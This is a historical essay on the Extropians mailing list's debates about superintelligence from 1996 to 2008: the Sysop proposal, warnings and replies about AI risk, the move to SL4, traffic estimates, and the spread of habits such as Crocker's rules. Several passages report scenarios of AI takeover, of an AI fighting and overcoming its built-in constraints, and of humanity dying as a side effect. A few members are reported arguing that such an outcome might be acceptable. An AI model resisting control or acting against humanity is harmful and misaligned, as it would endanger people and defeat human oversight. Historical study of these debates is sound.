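Yudkowsky thought that if the Sysop did not turn against people within a few hours, they would be "safe forever". Den Otter replied that a few hours might be thousands of years to such a fast mind, and that the longer it existed, the more chances it had to go wrong. He called failure almost a mathematical certainty, but whether it is depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first hour and halves every hour after that, the total risk never reaches 20%. If the chance stays at one in a million a year, failure is almost certain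 within a billion years. Yudkowsky expected the risk to fall quickly because the Sysop would soon finish thinking about its basic goals, though this would not protect it from every later fault.

Others also disliked the idea of a single ruler. Sayke called it "theocracy" and wanted a very simple program that would only manage uploads. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build one that simple. In September 2000, Leitl (2000) asked in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* how anyone could guarantee that a mind would keep its constraints while its complexity exploded. He was also "getting sick" of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be.

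Alex Bokov proposed the EarthWeb, a network of cooperating humans, as an alternative. He accepted that it would be less capable than Yudkowsky's AI but thought it would be easier to build and friendly to human goals by definition. Yudkowsky replied that the EarthWeb would be benevolent only some of the time.

In August 2001 Brian Atkins defended the Sysop by asking what other arrangement could be stable, apart from everyone's death. Anders Sandberg answered, "Stable states are dead states." That December, during another argument, Yudkowsky wrote that beliefs about the Sysop depended on beliefs about the singularity, but not the other way round. He then gave up defending the proposal and wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," and "Leave the Singularity blank."

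## How did a community of optimists receive warnings about AI?

Members readily debated these warnings. Within weeks of the list's opening to the public, several accepted that a superintelligence might kill everybody. They went straight on to discuss what values, laws or machines would prevent this, and hardly anyone suggested not building a superintelligence.

### The first warnings

On 25 August 1996 David Musick predicted that AI would far exceed human abilities, that people would lose control of it, and that present forms of life would not have much of a chance. He wrote, "I sort of think it's a good thing," reasoning that people are all for survival of the fittest when they are the fittest. Peter Voss (1996), in *Controlling AI (was: Thinking about the future...)*, quoted this and answered, "I'll die trying!" He wanted "major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology" first,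 so that builders could give an AI purposes like ours. He valued AI only to the extent that it improved his life and the lives of people dear to him. Voss later worked on AI with McFadzean and Legg.

Stephen de Vries asked whether Voss wouldn't like to invent an algorithm crucial to the organism that replaced humanity, and so live on through his ideas instead of his genes. Max More replied "NEITHER!", because he wanted to go on living himself. He promised to encourage AI researchers to build in values that would make their machines less likely to destroy humans. He also recommended a frightening novel about AI and cryonics, hoping it would make "the AI-at-any-cost folks" think again.

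Anders Sandberg expected people and machines to fill different niches and adapt to each other. Max More answered that people and machines might for a time depend on the same computer networks, where a superintelligence with no regard for humans could extort people on a huge scale. Hanson thought this gave too much weight to values. He replied that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico for reasons that have little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. Deterrence, law and mutual need keep the peace, and he thought they would also restrain AIs that owned property and had allies, as long as nobody enslaved the AIs. Voss objected that institutions rest on values.

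On 30 August Hanson added that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its kin as well. That evening Clemmensen described a danger that threats of punishment would not prevent. A superintelligence might gather all the matter in the solar system, including the sun, to get more computing power. Humanity would die as "a trivial side effect". He thought the machine would need people only for a few days or weeks, while it hired them by letter or telephone to make its tools. The idea of an AI that kills without malice therefore appeared on the public list two years before Bostrom's park-bench example.

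On 3 September, Bostrom was still considering malicious AI. He wrote that somebody would switch off a moderately clever AI if it misbehaved in a laboratory, but that a machine a million times faster than a brain might steer a whole society with suggestions that all seemed reasonable. If the only such machine were malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Clemmensen thought it could do so within weeks. Hanson conceded that "we would be at its mercy" if the rest of the world were far behind, but he expected several AIs of similar ability to police one another.

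Bostrom gave two answers the next day. The first AI might improve itself so fast that the contest would be over before anyone noticed it. And even if progress was slow, later AIs might inherit the first one's values, or come from the same powerful group, so the AIs meant to police it might agree with it. He also wondered whether sufficiently intelligent minds might all see that annihilating humans was for the best, and whether "we should perhaps let it happen" in that case. By December 1998 he was saying he would protect humans even if doing so was slightly immoral.

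### Freeman's objection to haste

In November 1996, Tim Freeman wrote privately to Yudkowsky after reading his web pages, which made reaching the singularity as soon as possible the interim goal. Freeman warned about losing the singularity, but did not say that a superintelligence would be hostile. Yudkowsky forwarded the exchange to the list on 22 November in *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996).

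Freeman wanted to reach the singularity "with as high a probability as possible", even if that took longer. He thought the suffering caused by waiting would be small compared with what everyone would lose if it never came. Nobody knew how to make even one transhuman stable, let alone a society of them. He thought there was a good chance that the singularity would not arrive by 2035, and he advised people to prepare for a wait by eating fewer calories and signing up for cryonics.

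Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable one, because humanity was running out of time. He wrote that if the singularity had not happened by 2035, it never would. He thought even an unstable transhuman could probably reach it in three months. His advice about the society that would follow was "Just don't worry."

They shared a goal but disagreed about the facts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rushed attempt has a 50% chance of going well and that ten years of preparation would raise this to 70%. Waiting is then the better choice if civilisation's chance of destroying itself is below about 3.3% a year. Yudkowsky gave no such figure, but he also thought there was little for preparation to improve. "The Powers will be ethical," he told Freeman. "I am more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow."

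Freeman also worried that people revived from cryonic suspension might be nothing more than pets. He saw no important difference between being irrelevant and being dead. Yudkowsky answered that a Power could easily upgrade them, and asked why it wouldn't bother.

### How members answered

By then Musick had stopped thinking that humanity's replacement was a good thing. On 16 November, in *Transforming Ourselves*, he told members to merge with their machines and train their minds, or be destroyed (Musick, 1996). The next day, in the same thread, Lyle Burkhead (1996) pointed out that governments and corporations are also human creations that we do not fully control. Michael Lorrey called the problem "an easy one" and advised raising the machines as our children.

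Musick answered Burkhead on 18 November. He compared humans to bacteria in the soil where somebody wants to build a house. He thought advanced machines would see us as a waste of matter and energy, and might turn off the sun for the same reason. "I hate to be a doomsayer," he wrote, and asked someone to convince him he was wrong. Forste suggested that advanced beings might use people for certain kinds of thinking, much as people use calculators. On 22 November, Musick was considering how better links between brains and computers would make that more likely.

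Most replies to warnings were of five kinds, and all five came up again after 1996:

| Reply | Example from 1996 | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is not real | Forste, 3 September | Brown, March 1999 |
| The danger is a price worth paying | Musick, quoted by Voss, 25 August | Yudkowsky, December 1998 |
| Nobody can stop or delay it | Musick, 18 November | Fabulich, March 2000 |
| Controlling an AI is coercion | Yudkowsky, 8 December | Brown, February 1999 |
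| Better design will solve it | *controlling AI*, 27 August | Bostrom, December 1998 |

Hanson's answer does not belong in any row, since he accepted the danger and relied on laws and rivals to contain it.

Eric Watt Forste (1996) gave the most developed denial, in *Thinking about the future...*. Forste agreed that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation if that was its main aim, but thought it would give priority to all the other projects that people could help with. Most humans control a taste for violence for similar reasons. In another message that evening, Forste recommended the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices make use of local knowledge nobody could ever collect in one place. On this view, a superintelligence would do better to trade with five billion people, who already had eyes and hands, than to build its own. This is a good reason for it to cooperate at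 first, but Clemmensen had already explained why the reason might no longer apply within weeks.

Yudkowsky based his denial on ethics. On 22 November he wrote that the Powers would work out the meaning of life and, if human life had any, would upload and upgrade us. They would not need a survival instinct, because nobody could threaten them. Ten days later he admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers "not bound by ethics". Whether a Power obeyed the ethics it discovered, he wrote, would depend on how well it could redesign itself and on how its "pleasure centers" worked. He still thought any Power able to threaten humanity would obey, but he was now much less certain and called this "just my professional opinion".

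In one of the most fearful messages of 1996, sent on 8 December, Yudkowsky warned against a proposed safety measure. Another member had written that superintelligence need not bring "sophistication of values", which was close to Bostrom's argument of 1998, and had suggested permanently fixing certain values in a new Power. Yudkowsky called this "THE GREATEST KNOWN DANGER TO HUMANITY!" He argued that grey goo might at least leave some survivors, but a Power with one unerasable goal would have the mind of a god and "the emotional maturity of a flatworm". It would fight its constraints, almost certainly win, and might then turn on humanity.

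*controlling AI* (1996), by a list member whose name is missing from the archived copy, had proposed a gentler kind of built-in value. Designers would make an AI love humans as people love their friends, children or pets. Such an AI would want its own creations to love us too, so the love would survive each redesign. Bostrom used much the same reasoning in 1999 to argue that an AI would keep its values. The 1996 author would not mind being a superintelligence's pet, given reasonable freedom, and mentioned a well-kept dog, but dog owners also decide whether their dogs breed and when to have them put down.

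Sandberg doubted that preassigned goals would last in a system flexible enough to change them. He preferred AI to start as an extension of the human mind, so that people would enter the posthuman world as an old but indispensable part of it, like the brainstem. He also liked the idea from David Brin's stories of raising AIs like children. But human children are born with a capacity for attachment, and someone would have to design one for a machine before raising it like a child could help.

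The big argument about weapons in 1997 was about nanotechnology, and AI played only a small part in it.

### Optimism and "Singularity-worship"

More's principle of Dynamic Optimism let extropians acknowledge a danger as long as it did not dominate their thinking. The Extropy Institute later wrote that its principles took shape in response to "opportunities, challenges, and dangers". In his own messages of August 1996, a month after reposting the principles, More agreed that humans could be at risk and immediately treated the risk as a job for AI researchers. The principles did forbid waiting for a saviour, and to some members the Powers were beginning to look like one.

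On 2 December 1996 Sandberg posted his "bi-monthly reaction" to the singularity: "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" He complained that too many extropians treated it as inevitable and easy, with no better evidence than Marxists had for the dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper. In *Singularity-worship*, Forste (1996) quoted him and regretted that "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list. Nobody agreed on what it was, when it would happen or whether it would be good. Forste asked how many subscribers were working on free software instead.

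Yudkowsky replied that evening to "my good Lyle and More", presumably Burkhead and Max More. He quoted the complaints that "there will be no Singularity" and that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity", without naming who had made them. He protested that he wasn't idle, since he had published a guide to raising intelligence. He wanted to make transhumans as soon as possible and let them handle everything else.

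He then divided problems into two groups. People had to solve the "pre-Singularity" problems, such as AI and nanotechnology, themselves. The "post-Singularity" problems included whether the singularity was a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical, and he thought "Almost certainly" and "of course" were sufficient answers to these. His critics were wrong to call him passive about technology, but he was passive about safety, because he left the question of a machine's ethics until after it existed, when it would be too late to change the design.

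The critics hardly discussed whether the singularity would be safe. They saw it as an unproven forecast that distracted people from useful work, and they had little reason to worry about the dangers of something they doubted would happen. Peter McCluskey came closest to the subject on 5 December. He found the singularity motivating because one person might make the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would find that responsibility terrifying and would ask politicians to make sure the singularity never happened. When McCluskey admitted that the singularity made him more complacent about research on cryonics, Leitl replied, "See? The harm's done, already." Leitl added in a postscript that he was not doing any such research either.

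On 28 December Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology. The same day, a member who said his IQ was 160 feared that an AI with an IQ of 1,600 might start Armageddon because it was annoyed with us. Yudkowsky (1996), in *SI: Unimaginative extrapolations*, replied by quoting a clergyman who had calculated the dimensions of heaven and reported that it had no slums. His point was that the member, like the clergyman, had projected his own life onto something beyond him. The member had indeed given the AI a human temper, but an AI can be dangerous without one, as Clemmensen had explained in August.

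### What members conceded to Bill Joy

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the mass-market magazine *Wired* that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He said humanity should give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment.

That month a member went to Stanford to hear Joy debate Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and others, and sent the list a long account. Joy mainly feared that disturbed people would make deadly germs in their basements, and the member understood him to put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. The member thought many of Joy's concerns were valid, and had never got the impression from the list that extinction was not a real possibility.

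The member rejected Joy's remedy, relinquishment. Joy had given few details of how it would work beyond pointing to arms control treaties and their inspections, and to the member, his approach seemed authoritarian and designed to make him famous. The member sided with Merkle but criticized him for making jokes instead of answering Joy. As a safeguard, Merkle proposed broadcasting instructions to tiny machines so that they could not run wild alone, much as Yudkowsky had suggested in 1997. The member noticed that anyone who found a security flaw could broadcast bad instructions.

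One member's account may not represent everyone, but other messages support it. In May, Stross and Yudkowsky discussed how nanotechnology might destroy the biosphere, and neither treated the idea as absurd. In a 2001 list of policies, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "Selective Support". These members already believed the dangers existed, so Joy's article changed few minds on that point.

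The Stanford panel did little for the debate about AI's goals. It argued about how soon machines would match people and whether to give up dangerous research. By the member's account, a superhuman machine's goals were not one of its main subjects.

### Goertzel on the people left behind

In *The Extropian Creed*, written that September, Ben Goertzel complained instead that extropians cared too little about anyone who could not keep up. His main example was a 1993 interview in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec what robots would do to society. Moravec said it didn't matter what people did, because "they're going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He replied "But I would" when Dery refused to compare the poor to extinct reptiles.

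Goertzel granted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and that Max More imagined a benevolent superman. But he found it telling that libertarians who expected wealth to trickle down to the poor wrote so little about how this would happen. He recalled that when he once suggested to the list that compassion was a universal value, members replied with some insults and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, then went back to their previous subjects. He dated this to four or five years earlier, when newcomers had to pay after 30 days. The fee probably ended in July 1996, so his message is likely missing from the public archive, and nobody can check his account.

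Moravec is also weak evidence about the list, since there is no proof that he ever posted there. When Musick said something similar in August 1996, Voss and More both objected strongly, but mostly on their own behalf, which supports Goertzel's criticism as much as it answers it. Clemmensen is a better counterexample. In September 1996 he hoped that a superintelligence would make "the uplifting of all humans" one of its goals, and he was trying to work out how transhumanists could bring that about. More's later argument that a richer Africa would benefit everyone is another reply, though it gives no reason to help people who have nothing to trade. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* had separate questions about people who struggle for the basics of life and about the place of the poor and disabled in a transhumanist future, so the Institute at least expected the complaint.

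Goertzel concluded that people should read the extropians because they had thought about parts of the future "more thoroughly than just about anyone else". He was also relieved that they seemed very unlikely to gain any power.

### Yudkowsky starts designing safe goals

In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted an AI with no built-in goals at all. By March 2000 he was proposing default instructions for the Sysop, and on 15 June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length treatment of the subject. The question he had labelled "post-Singularity" in 1996 had become his main work. Nine months after his essay on the extropians, Goertzel supplied a blurb calling *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

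Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be friendly from the moment it could make plans in the real world, and to stay friendly however far it advanced. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI improved. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. Both rules are consistent with his 1996 warning about leashes, but he now wrote that failure could do unlimited harm and that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity".

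He discussed an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. The deaths are a side effect, like the one Clemmensen described. Yudkowsky pointed out that everybody who hears the story knows at once that the AI has done something unfriendly, so people must have the knowledge needed to make that judgment. He hoped to build an AI that fully understood this knowledge, though it would also have to care, as Bostrom had told Brown in 1999.

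He kept some of his old faith. He wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But in 1996 he had expected any Power to be wiser than its makers, and he now thought they would have to design it so that it could be.

The book still included the Sysop, and the idea still bothered libertarians. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* summarises a 2025 recollection by someone who heard Yudkowsky present the idea to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The five objected, in good humour, that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The tone of the meeting is hard to confirm because so few people were there and the recollection came so many years later, but sayke and den Otter had made much the same objection on the list in 2000.

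In 2004 Yudkowsky called his belief that a superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent a mistake. Looking back in 2008, he wrote that his reasons for taking up the problem mattered less than the fact that he had started to think full-time and technically about how to give an AI a morality, after years of finding excuses not to. He wrote that account eight years after the events, but it fits the messages from the time. When he wrote the Sysop's instructions in March 2000, he still expected the Sysop to drop them if it discovered an objective morality. He seems to have begun designing safe goals as a fallback, before he accepted that a superintelligence without them would be dangerous.

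## Why did the superintelligence debate leave the list?

In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced on 5 April that he was starting another mailing list, for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. He called the Extropians list its "original parent", but reported repeated complaints that members there didn't talk enough about what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many low-quality posts.

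Yudkowsky would approve each subscriber himself. He wanted people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and since he expected to have plenty of brains and little money, he would admit "any random millionaire" who was slightly interested. Everyone else would have to be able to spell, reason and stay on topic. He would remove those who couldn't, with a "gentle referral to the Extropian mailing list".

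Yudkowsky feared a "nightmare scenario" in which "a bunch of enthusiastic idiots" sent in impractical proposals and argued with every post on ideological grounds until the serious members left. Some Extropians evidently wondered whether they would qualify for the Singularitarians list. Four days later, in *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) told them it was not only for the rich. But he turned away people who were just curious, because he thought members would be less willing to share proprietary ideas in front of them. He considered sending the Extropians a weekly summary instead.

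### A list that banned the debate

The new list could not have taken over the debate about superintelligence, because its rules excluded most of it. Members were not to discuss whether a future was "desirable in principle", and could mention ethics only briefly, for instance to oppose a specific proposal. Yudkowsky allowed articles on general strategy, but after one response and one answer from the author, the two members had to go back to the Extropians list or wait a week and write a counter-article. Bostrom, Brown and Yudkowsky had spent that February and March arguing about whether to give an AI fixed values, and almost all their messages would have broken these rules.

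Lyle Burkhead posted a parody, *LIST: the Gooies*, the day after the list was due to open. Burkhead (1999) complained that "Everybody talks about the Grey Goo, but nobody *does* anything about it," and invited subscribers to help bring it about as fast as possible. Much of the text is Yudkowsky's, with "goo" in place of "Singularity". The substitution works because Yudkowsky had ruled out discussing whether the goal was good.

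Specialised lists already existed in 1998, but the main arguments stayed on the Extropians list. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai announced a list called "everything" that January for the idea that all possible universes exist. In September Mitchell Porter started one on the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) recommended a third, "transtopia", for people who wanted practical ways to survive the singularity.

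Little is known about what happened to the Singularitarian list, partly because Yudkowsky told its members to treat messages as semi-confidential. In November 1999 he was considering an encrypted list, and told the Extropians that if they heard no more about it, they "shouldn't take that silence as being ominous". A copy of *The Plan to Singularity* that he last changed in April 2001 still includes an invitation to join the Singularitarian list. But in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide from about the same period, Worley referred readers with further questions to the Extropians list or a newer one called SL4.

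### SL4

SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find ideas about the future. The SL4 list was running by 12 March 2000 on the same free service as the Singularitarian list, which it probably replaced, although nobody seems to have recorded a formal handover.

SL4 was open to the kind of argument the 1999 rules had excluded. On 12 March a subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* story about Bill Joy's forthcoming article in *Wired*. Three weeks later Greg A, who ran a software company, made a proposal about what future to want, which was to extend human control of the universe through automation, but slowly enough to protect "our essential humanity". Yudkowsky had not yet moved his own arguments to SL4, since he posted the Sysop proposal to the Extropians list, also on 12 March.

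Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished SL4 from the Extropians list in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. He told the Extropians that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". More had wanted something similar from his members-only list in 1998, but the basics he had in mind were extropian values, while Yudkowsky's were ideas about AI and the singularity.

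The separation was friendly. The Extropy Institute hosted SL4's first live chat on its own server, and at the end of the year Yudkowsky (2002) advertised SL4's January chat to the Extropians in *Annual SL4 CHAT*. SL4's chat page, from about 2004, describes the two organisations as unaffiliated but notes "considerable overlap" between the people in their chat rooms, so joining SL4 did not necessarily mean leaving the Extropians.

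### How busy the list was

The archive software appears to have numbered the messages in order and put each number in the message's web address, so subtracting one number from a later one gives the number of messages sent in between. More's notice of 29 May 1998 is number 24,298 and Yudkowsky's announcement of April 1999 is number 35,623, so members sent 11,325 messages in a little over ten months. The later dates in the table come from messages by Yudkowsky, Russell, More and Yudkowsky, in that order. The last row covers extropy-chat from 1 October 2003 to Vita-More's letter of May 2006.

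| Period | Messages | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1998 to 5 April 1999 | 11,325 | 1,100 |
| 5 April 1999 to 3 January 2000 | 14,454 | 1,600 |
| 3 January to 3 November 2000 | 20,999 | 2,100 |
| 3 November 2000 to 4 October 2001 | 22,431 | 2,000 |
| 4 October 2001 to 31 December 2002 | 24,636 | 1,650 |
| October 2003 to 3 May 2006 | 26,625 | 860 |

These are estimates, because the numbering may include duplicates and skip lost messages. But a second copy of the archive, which restarts its numbering each quarter, gives nearly the same total, about 3,780 messages, for 5 April to 16 June 1999. Single months could be well above or below the average. August 2000, for example, had about a fifth fewer messages than usual for that year.

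The share of messages about AI is much harder to estimate. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, has about 350 subject lines. Seven of them (2%) mention AI, minds or the singularity, though one of these is about the Burning Man festival. Adding robots and uploading brings the total to 17 (5%). The true share was probably higher, because members often discussed AI under other headings. The number of messages under each subject line could also vary from one to a hundred. One month can't show whether the share was rising or falling. That would require the same count for other months up to 2005, preferably using the messages themselves.

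The list was at its busiest in 2000 and 2001, just after SL4 opened, so the debate began to move before the list declined. At that time, a subscriber who cared mainly about superintelligence was receiving about seventy messages a day, most of them about other subjects.

### What drove the debate away

Noise and repetition are the best-supported causes, because the people who left had complained about them beforehand. In June 1999, in *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, even Max More suggested shutting the main list down while the Institute reconsidered its purpose, since it lacked "the quality and civility that I desire". He proposed replacing it at first with an anything-goes list, and then with a set of lists with clear rules for particular topics. He wasn't sure whether AI should have its own list or share one with other technologies. The list stayed as it was, and nine months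 later people who wanted a forum centred on the singularity had one outside the Institute.

The Singularity Institute gave Yudkowsky another reason to spend less time on a general list. In 1999 he had wanted to build AI through an open-source project with volunteers around the world and industry-wide backing, so arguing with hundreds of technically minded strangers was a sensible way to recruit. After the institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that a private research team would design the seed AI. A small team needed a few very good people, and he could look for them on SL4. He still debated with the Extropians, however, and defended the Sysop there until December 2001.

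Politics probably came later and mattered less. SL4 had already been open for a year and a half when Russell Whitaker started a list called "exi-liberty" for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings", within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. On 4 October More told Whitaker to go ahead, but to drop "exi" from the name because the Extropy Institute was not sponsoring the list. He didn't mention the attacks, so only the timing connects them with the new list. Traffic on the main list fell by almost a fifth over the next fifteen months, and arguments about the war may have driven some members away.

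Technical trouble helps to explain why the list changed platforms, but not why the debate about AI moved to SL4. In April 2002, after a software upgrade, McFadzean connected the list to a web bulletin board, so that a message posted on either appeared on both. Faulty software would have driven members away from the threads on nutrition and guns as well as those on AI.

Blogs came too late to start the move. Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, after extropy-chat had already averaged about half the old list's traffic for two and a half years. Blogs better explain what happened to SL4. LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Overcoming Bias, opened in 2009. That December the Singularity Institute (SIAI) advertised on SL4 for visiting fellows and said it would welcome people unlike "the typical LW-er". It evidently expected SL4's readers to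 know what a typical LessWrong user was like.

### The end of the Institute

The list moved to extropy-chat in 2003, though no announcement of the move is known. On 3 May 2006 the Extropy Institute's president, Vita-More, told extropy-chat that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute. Its website would become a reference library on transhumanism, and the board would turn to promoting the Proactionary Principle, More's proposal that people should weigh what is lost by restricting a technology as well as the risks of allowing it. Vita-More hoped the principle would narrow the gap between conservatives and people who welcomed progress.

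She counted "the famed 'extropians' and 'extropy-chat' email lists" among the Institute's achievements, but didn't mention AI anywhere in the letter. The Institute's last big event, in 2004, had been a summit about the conservative backlash against new technology. With those priorities, the Institute had little reason to try to bring the superintelligence debate back from SL4. The list had cost very little to run, and it continued without the Institute.

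### Whether the list declined

Boyd Kane, who built the archive explorer, had understood that the original list "kinda fizzled out". Adrian Tymes, who had posted on both lists, disagreed in the comments on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Tymes wrote that the old list "ran into technical hiccups" and then resumed on a new platform, and that extropy-chat was its true continuation "in practically every sense". As evidence, Tymes pointed Kane to the first month of the new archive, saying that most of the old list's frequent posters appeared there.

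Tymes's test is a good way to tell whether the community survived the move, but it doesn't measure how much those people wrote afterwards. Between the end of 2002 and the spring of 2006, the average fell from about 1,650 messages a month to about 860. The decline seems to have continued. Extropy-chat accounts for roughly 126,000 of the messages in Kane's explorer. Subtracting the 26,625 sent by May 2006 leaves about 99,000 for the two decades since, or a little over 400 a month. The list moved, as Tymes said, and it also shrank, but "fizzling out" is too strong for a forum that still averaged more than a dozen messages a day.

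Kane also asked whether the newer list had kept the old one's spirit. Tymes thought some recent discussions felt different because a few predictions had started to come true. Self-improving AI was no longer just a hypothetical, Tymes wrote, since there were now "at least technically qualifying examples of it in public evidence". Members also now had to treat politics as a substantial risk in some scenarios. There was still some futurism on the list, and some members were still trying to build the future themselves, "to varying degrees of success".

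## Which habits of debate reached later forums?

The clearest case is Crocker's rules, a promise not to take offence at blunt criticism. People on the Extropians list were using the name by 1999, and people on LessWrong still do. Other habits are harder to trace because the same few people argued on several of these forums, and much of what now looks distinctive was common on the internet in the 1990s.

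### Crocker's rules

Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer on the list who later helped shape Wikipedia's early rules, thought people took offence too easily. In *Crocker's Rules (WAS: Women, fire...)*, posted on 28 September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) declared that he was following Crocker's Rules. He took them to mean that other people could say anything to him, and "if I take offense, it's my fault". He expected to benefit because people could tell him unpleasant truths without spending time softening them.

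No earlier use of the name is known. SL4 can't have been the source, since *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. But Yudkowsky wrote that he had "always construed" the rules this way, so somebody had probably used the name before, on the list or elsewhere.

Finney objected within the hour. He wrote that almost nobody else followed such rules, so a blunt speaker would constantly give offence and then waste time making amends. He preferred a maxim from computer network design, to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Yudkowsky replied that this was "pretty much" the idea, because the rules applied only to what a person heard and did not permit that person to be rude to others.

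Crocker went further. He described a scale from 1 to 10, on which speakers at 1 apologise for every slight and speakers at 10 are as inflammatory as they like while listeners put up with it. He placed himself at 8 or 9, opposed laws against libel, and suspected that most offence arose when a reasonable speaker met a bad listener. He was describing how everybody should behave, but later forums adopted Yudkowsky's version, which is a promise that people make for themselves.

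Dan Fabulich objected to that version too. He argued that if the rules were good, everybody ought to follow them, so a follower would have to regard most other people as lazy or stupid and would find it hard to be polite to them. Yudkowsky answered that following the rules was a skill, like mathematics or building bridges, and that lacking it was no disgrace. He had already conceded to Finney that people who adopted the rules under peer pressure might ruin their chances of ever learning them properly. When a forum's most admired members have declared Crocker's rules, others will feel that kind of pressure even if nobody intends it.

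SL4's website later explained the rules, and LessWrong's users kept both the name and the warning that declaring them does not entitle anyone to insult other people. The name is unusual and Yudkowsky was active on all three forums, so the overlap is almost certainly not a coincidence.

### Habits with several possible sources

Members usually replied passage by passage, quoting a few lines and answering them before quoting the next few. Posts and comments on Overcoming Bias often quote opponents too, but this is not evidence of extropian influence because, as Kane noted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, most mailing lists worked the same way.

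Members also liked to invent words. In 1995 *The Observer* found "a whole mini-dictionary" of them, including "cryocrastination", presumably the habit of putting off signing up for cryonics. Most of this slang stayed within the movement, but working terms such as "upload" and "Friendly AI" lasted. LessWrong also has a large private vocabulary, though some of its best-known phrases came from elsewhere. *Rationalism before the Sequences*, a memoir whose author is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky, traces "the map is not the territory" to General Semantics, a system of clear thinking that Alfred Korzybski published in 1933. (The Sequences are the essays Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.) The memoir also names 1940s science fiction and Zen Buddhism as sources, and its author checked with Yudkowsky which of the books he had read. People who had read the same books could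 therefore develop similar habits without ever seeing the list.

The list's tolerance of strange premises is another habit it shared with science fiction fans. Crocker wrote, "We are all radicals here," and argued that people who questioned ageing and death should be willing to question politeness as well. Particular premises are better evidence of the list's influence than general tolerance is. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI in 2008, both assumed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. The collected debate has a postscript on cryonics, in which Hanson's contribution is titled "We Agree: Get Froze". Few groups would have found both ideas unremarkable, and the two men had been discussing them with extropians since the 1990s.

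The habit of stating probabilities reached later forums less directly. Yudkowsky had given the Extropians list numbers for almost everything, and admitted to inventing at least one of them. According to *my recollection of how this all got started*, a memoir by someone who moved from the Extropians to SL4, Yudkowsky became absorbed in Bayes' theorem during the SL4 years. The theorem is a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, though it does not supply the starting probability. The memoirist recalled that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem out of exasperation at the memoirist's failure to apply it, and said of SL4's members that "Our epistemics were garbage", meaning that they reasoned badly. If that is right, LessWrong's careful attention to probability was partly an attempt to repair the habits of the earlier forums.

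Hanson took the idea of betting markets with him to later forums. *The Observer*'s 1995 article described his plan for an "ideas futures market", where people would trade on claims about the future in the hope of speeding up human thought. In December 2008 he suggested on Overcoming Bias that such markets might correct AI developers who were too confident of their own safety. He would probably have suggested this even without the list. The habit of betting on disagreements also has several sources. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet Bryan Caplan about whether the world would end by 2030, but Caplan is an economist with a long record of public bets and had no need to learn the habit from extropians.

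### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Overcoming Bias is the best example of how later forums improved on the mailing list. It ran mainly through November and December 2008, and thousands of readers followed it, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 1996 the two men had disagreed in messages of a few lines about whether smarter minds would quickly create still smarter ones. Hanson's whole reply to recursive Moore's Law, for example, was two numbered sentences.

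The debate had made some progress by 8 September 1998, when Hanson asked for an argument that did not depend on analogy. Yudkowsky replied, "Basically, 'I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work'". He expected a seed AI to advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence would either be enough to produce the next gain or not. Hanson still thought big wins were rare.

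| | 1996 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's forecast | "just a faster growth rate" | Probably a new kind of growth, with the economy doubling every week to month |
| Hanson's evidence against isolated self-improvement | Groups had tried it "with poor success" | A named case, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory |
| Yudkowsky's forecast | Infinite computer power four years after machines match human researchers | Much faster progress, with no figures or dates |
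| Main disagreement | Whether getting smarter gets harder too quickly | Whether one AI can suddenly overtake everybody else |

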